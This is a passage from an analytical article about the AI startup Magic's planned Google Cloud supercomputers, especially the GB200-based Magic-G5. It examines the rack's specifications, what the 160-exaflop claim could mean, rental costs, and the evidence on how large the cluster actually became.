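*Power & grid demand*, a web page with a June 2026 copy of the 25 largest clusters in Epoch AI's data, lists no Magic machine. The list appears to leave out planned clusters, and its smallest entry, in Finland, has exactly 8,000 H100s. If the copy is accurate, the Epoch AI data it came from had no larger operating Magic cluster, though one of the same size could have just missed the list.

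Satellite images, which Epoch AI uses for its newer database, are unlikely to help. Epoch's formula for power use gives about 12 megawatts for 8,000 H100s. That could be a small part of a large data centre, and the images cannot show which customer is renting which machines.

Magic, Google and Ben Chess, the engineer who was to work on Magic's supercomputers, do not seem to have later said publicly that Magic-G4 was finished or in use. Magic did not mention it in its September 2026 account of two years of training runs, although it had an obvious reason to describe its hardware there. Magic may have dropped the name, merged the cluster into a larger one or returned the GPUs to Google when the rental ended.

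## Magic-G5: the planned GB200 machine

Magic-G5 was the larger of the two supercomputers Magic announced in August 2024. Magic described both under a heading that mentioned only a GB200 NVL72 cluster. By September 2026 the company was using GB200s, but there is no sign that it had the tens of thousands of GPUs described in 2024.

### The rack

A GB200 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack containing 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's Grace CPUs. NVIDIA lists 13.4 terabytes of GPU memory for the rack. NVLink connects all 72 GPUs, compared with only eight in an H100 machine. It carries 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU, or 900 gigabytes per second in each direction.

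According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, each GPU has one 400-gigabit network card for sending data outside the rack. The card can send 50 gigabytes per second, which is an eighteenth of the NVLink speed, the same ratio as in Magic-G4's A3 Mega machines. Both connections are twice as fast as in Magic-G4, but the bigger change is that NVLink connects each GPU to 71 others rather than seven.

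Google rents out the rack as A4X virtual machines. Each has four of the GPUs and 2,000 gigabits per second of network bandwidth, according to Google Cloud's *Accelerator-optimized machines*, so a full rack consists of 18 virtual machines.

### What 72 linked GPUs offer

The larger group helps with training because some ways of dividing a model among GPUs need constant communication. When engineers split each layer's calculations among several GPUs, the GPUs have to combine their partial results in every layer, thousands of times a minute. This is practical over NVLink but usually too slow over the network, so engineers rarely split a layer among more than eight H100s.

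Racks also exchange results faster than A3 Mega machines do. In the earlier example of a model with 30 billion parameters, each A3 Mega machine needed at least 0.6 seconds to send its 120 gigabytes of corrections. A rack holding one copy of the same model could send them through its 72 faster network cards in about 0.03 seconds.

Mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token, benefit most. The GPUs have to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. SemiAnalysis attributes the rack's lead in running large models of this kind to its ability to spread the experts over dozens of chips without using the slower network. Magic's recent models are probably of this type. The company says it trains models with a trillion parameters, but if V5 had used that many for every token, its training compute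 would have covered only about 270 billion tokens, while the rivals in Magic's comparison trained on 15 trillion or more.

The GB200's main advantage for long contexts is memory. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, more than the 640 gigabytes in a machine with eight H100s. One GB200 rack could hold the model and a KV cache for about 24 million tokens. A cache for 100 million tokens would need about four racks. If Magic's substitute for attention needs as little memory as the company claimed, one rack could serve many users with 100-million-token contexts at once.

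NVIDIA advertises projected speeds of four times the H100's for training and 30 times for inference. The training figure compares two clusters of about 32,800 GPUs on a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters. The inference figure assumes inputs of 32,768 tokens, so it is a poor guide to speed with contexts of millions of tokens. Early customers reported smaller gains. According to Buck's *Thousands of NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs Now Live at CoreWeave*, the AI company Cohere reported training up to three times as fast as on the previous generation, and Mistral twice as fast, both before optimising their software for the new chips. At 16 bits, a Blackwell GPU's theoretical speed is about 2.5 times an H100's.

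### Three descriptions of its size

Even 20,000 GPUs, the low end of "tens of thousands", would fill 278 racks. Magic promised only the "ability to scale" to that level "over time". Vahdat wrote that Magic would be "scaling up to tens of thousands of GPUs", which sounds firmer, but he gave a date, early 2025, only for the start. He also wrote that Magic would "migrate" to the new hardware, which could mean that Magic-G5 would gradually replace the H100s rather than run beside them.

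In the announcement, Buck called the machine "one of the largest installations" to date, which ranks it against others at the time but doesn't give its size. In January 2025, a deployment of just two GB200 racks, or 144 GPUs, by the cloud company Lambda was notable enough for Data Center Dynamics' *Google launches A4X VMs powered by Nvidia GB200 NVL72* to mention. A cluster of a few thousand GPUs could therefore have been among the largest that winter.

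All three descriptions would fit a machine that started with a modest number of racks in early 2025 and grew if Magic could pay for more. None of them includes a commitment to reach 20,000 GPUs by a particular date.

### What 160 exaflops could mean

The only other figure is Google's 160 exaflops, apparently for Magic-G4 and Magic-G5 together. Vahdat did not state the numerical precision, and a Blackwell GPU's advertised speed varies eightfold between the slowest and fastest settings normally used for AI.

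Part of that range comes from sparsity. If half of a model's numbers are zeros in a regular pattern, the chip can skip them and work twice as fast. NVIDIA includes this doubling in its highest advertised speeds, although developers seldom use sparsity when training large models. Speeds without the doubling are called "dense."

The table divides 160 exaflops by the speed of one GPU, in petaflops (thousandths of an exaflops). The last column subtracts the combined speed of 8,000 H100s before dividing, in case Magic-G4 had that many. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the 4-bit rows use its 8-bit speed.

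| Precision | Petaflops per Blackwell GPU | GPUs needed for 160 exaflops | GPUs needed besides 8,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, sparse | 20 | 8,000 | 6,400 |
| 4-bit, dense | 10 | 16,000 | 14,400 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 10 | 16,000 | 12,800 |
| 8-bit, dense | 5 | 32,000 | 28,800 |
| 16-bit, dense | 2.5 | 64,000 | 60,800 |

The dense 8-bit and 16-bit rows fit "tens of thousands" best, but Google's own ratings of the racks imply fewer GPUs. Mehta and Kim (2025), in *Google Cloud at GTC*, rated a rack at 720 petaflops at 8 bits, which is the sparse speed. At that rate, 160 exaflops is 222 racks, or 16,000 GPUs. In its report on the launch of Google's GB200 machines, Data Center Dynamics gave "more than one exaflop" per rack, which is possible only at the sparse 4-bit speed. At that speed, 160 exaflops would be 8,000 GPUs. The 160-exaflop figure therefore can't confirm that Google and Magic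 had agreed on tens of thousands of GPUs.

The 160-exaflop figure cannot refer to the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use to rank traditional supercomputers. A Blackwell GPU performs about 40 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so Magic would have needed four million GPUs. Data Center Dynamics' *Gen AI startup Magic partners with Google Cloud, closes $320m funding round* warned about this difference, noting that Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer, had scored 1.102 exaflops in a 64-bit test.

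Google's page gives the total as 160 exaflops, but TelecomTV gave it as 60. TelecomTV also changed Google's comparison with 160 billion people using calculators to 60 billion, so the difference was more than a slip in a single number. Its writer may have misread the figure at the start or seen a different version of the post.

### A year's rent

In January 2026, *Instance Pricing* from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs, listed four GB200 GPUs at $42 an hour, or $10.50 each. By December the company was charging $55.08, or $13.77 each. Renting 20,000 of them for a year (175 million GPU-hours) would cost $1.84 billion at the January price and $2.41 billion at the December price. Google Cloud charges less for Blackwell GPUs in ordinary eight-GPU machines, listing each machine at $64.44 an hour, which comes to $1.41 billion for 20,000 GPUs over a year.

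A customer that committed to thousands of GPUs for years would pay much less. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* estimates what a rack costs its owner by spreading a $5.68 million purchase over five years and adding the cost of data-centre space. If customers use the rack 80% to 90% of the time, the owner must charge $2.56 to $2.88 per GPU-hour to break even. At those rates, 20,000 GPUs would cost $449 million to $505 million a year, with no profit for the provider.

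Magic had raised $515 million in total, by the higher of the two published figures. A year of a 20,000-GPU machine would have used nearly all of that, even at cost price. At $4 per GPU-hour, a plausible price for a large commitment, all $320 million from the August 2024 round would have paid for about 9,000 GPUs for a year. With the money it had raised, Magic could afford a GB200 cluster of a few thousand GPUs, but not one of tens of thousands for long.

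### When Google had the hardware

NVIDIA was having trouble with Blackwell when Magic made its announcement. The press reported in August 2024 that a design flaw would delay the chips, and NVIDIA said later that month that it had solved the problem. In November, the press reported that NVIDIA had redesigned the 72-GPU racks because the chips were overheating.

Google showed its GB200 racks in October 2024 and released the A4X in preview in February 2025, roughly when Vahdat had expected. A preview gives customers early access before the normal commercial launch. On 18 March, Mehta and Kim wrote that the A4X was still in preview, with general availability "coming soon". They recommended it for models with long context windows, such as those Magic was building. They did not mention Magic, which Google had said would be one of the first users. The only customer they quoted, Hudson River Trading,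 had tested Google's eight-GPU Blackwell machines.

By April 2026 Google had large customers for its GB200s. NVIDIA wrote that OpenAI was using them on Google Cloud for some of its most demanding inference work, including for ChatGPT. The other leading laboratory it named was Thinking Machines Lab, which used the newer GB300. Suppliers name their best-known customers in such passages, so Magic's absence is only weak evidence that it wasn't using GB200s.

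### Comparison with clusters that exist

The first big GB200 customers at CoreWeave started with far fewer than 20,000 GPUs. According to Buck, Mistral was getting its "first thousand", and IBM was scaling up to thousands to train its Granite models. If Magic-G5 had reached 20,000 GPUs at that stage, it would have been many times the size of Mistral's first cluster, and Buck's earlier claim about its rank would have been correct.

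NVIDIA later wrote that it and OpenAI had set up the first GB200 NVL72 cluster with 100,000 GPUs, and that the cluster had completed several large training runs. Magic-G5, at 20,000 GPUs, would have been a fifth of that size.

### Was Magic-G5 built?

The best evidence is Magic's research update of September 2026, though it does not mention Magic-G5 or Google. Magic put the cost there at about $0.5 million "on GB200" for the smaller V5 run and about $4 million for the full-size run. It also tested competitors' models on GB200s and GB300s.

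The tests show that Magic had access to both kinds of hardware, but a single rack of each would have been enough to run them. The prices are slightly more ambiguous, because Magic could have converted its compute into GB200 prices without training on GB200s. That would be an odd choice if the company was training on another chip, so V5 very likely ran on GB200s.

The prices also allow a rough estimate of the cluster's size. At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, $4 million buys a million GPU-hours, which 1,000 GPUs would supply in six weeks and 20,000 in 50 hours. The assumed price is reasonable because it implies that each GPU sustained about 18% of its dense 16-bit speed, or up to 36% including attention and similar work. If Magic started the full-size V5 run after finishing V4 in July, the run can't have taken much more than two months, so it would have needed at least about 700 GPUs, but not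 necessarily tens of thousands.

Magic also wrote, "We don't have 100k chips yet, so there's only one way: algorithmic efficiency." Taken literally, this rules out only a cluster of 100,000 or more chips, but a company with 20,000 GB200s could also have trained for longer. At V5's implied speed, 20,000 GPUs could have done all the published V2 to V5 runs in about ten days. If experiments and failed runs had used another ten times that compute, the total would still have been less than four months. Reinforcement learning could have used some of the remaining time, but Magic described its test of V5 as a short run and wrote that it had yet to scale up this stage. A startup seems unlikely to pay for so many GPUs and leave them idle most of the time. The "thousands of GPUs" in Magic's 2026 job advertisements are also consistent with a smaller cluster.

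Neither Magic nor Google appears to have announced a delay, a cancellation or a change of supplier. A cancellation might never have become public, especially if the contract allowed Magic to expand without requiring it to. Google is still the most likely source of Magic's GB200s, given the 2024 agreement, but it was only the "preferred" provider, and CoreWeave and others also rent out GB200s. Magic probably had between several hundred and a few thousand GB200s in 2026. If they were on Google Cloud, they may be what Magic-G5 became.
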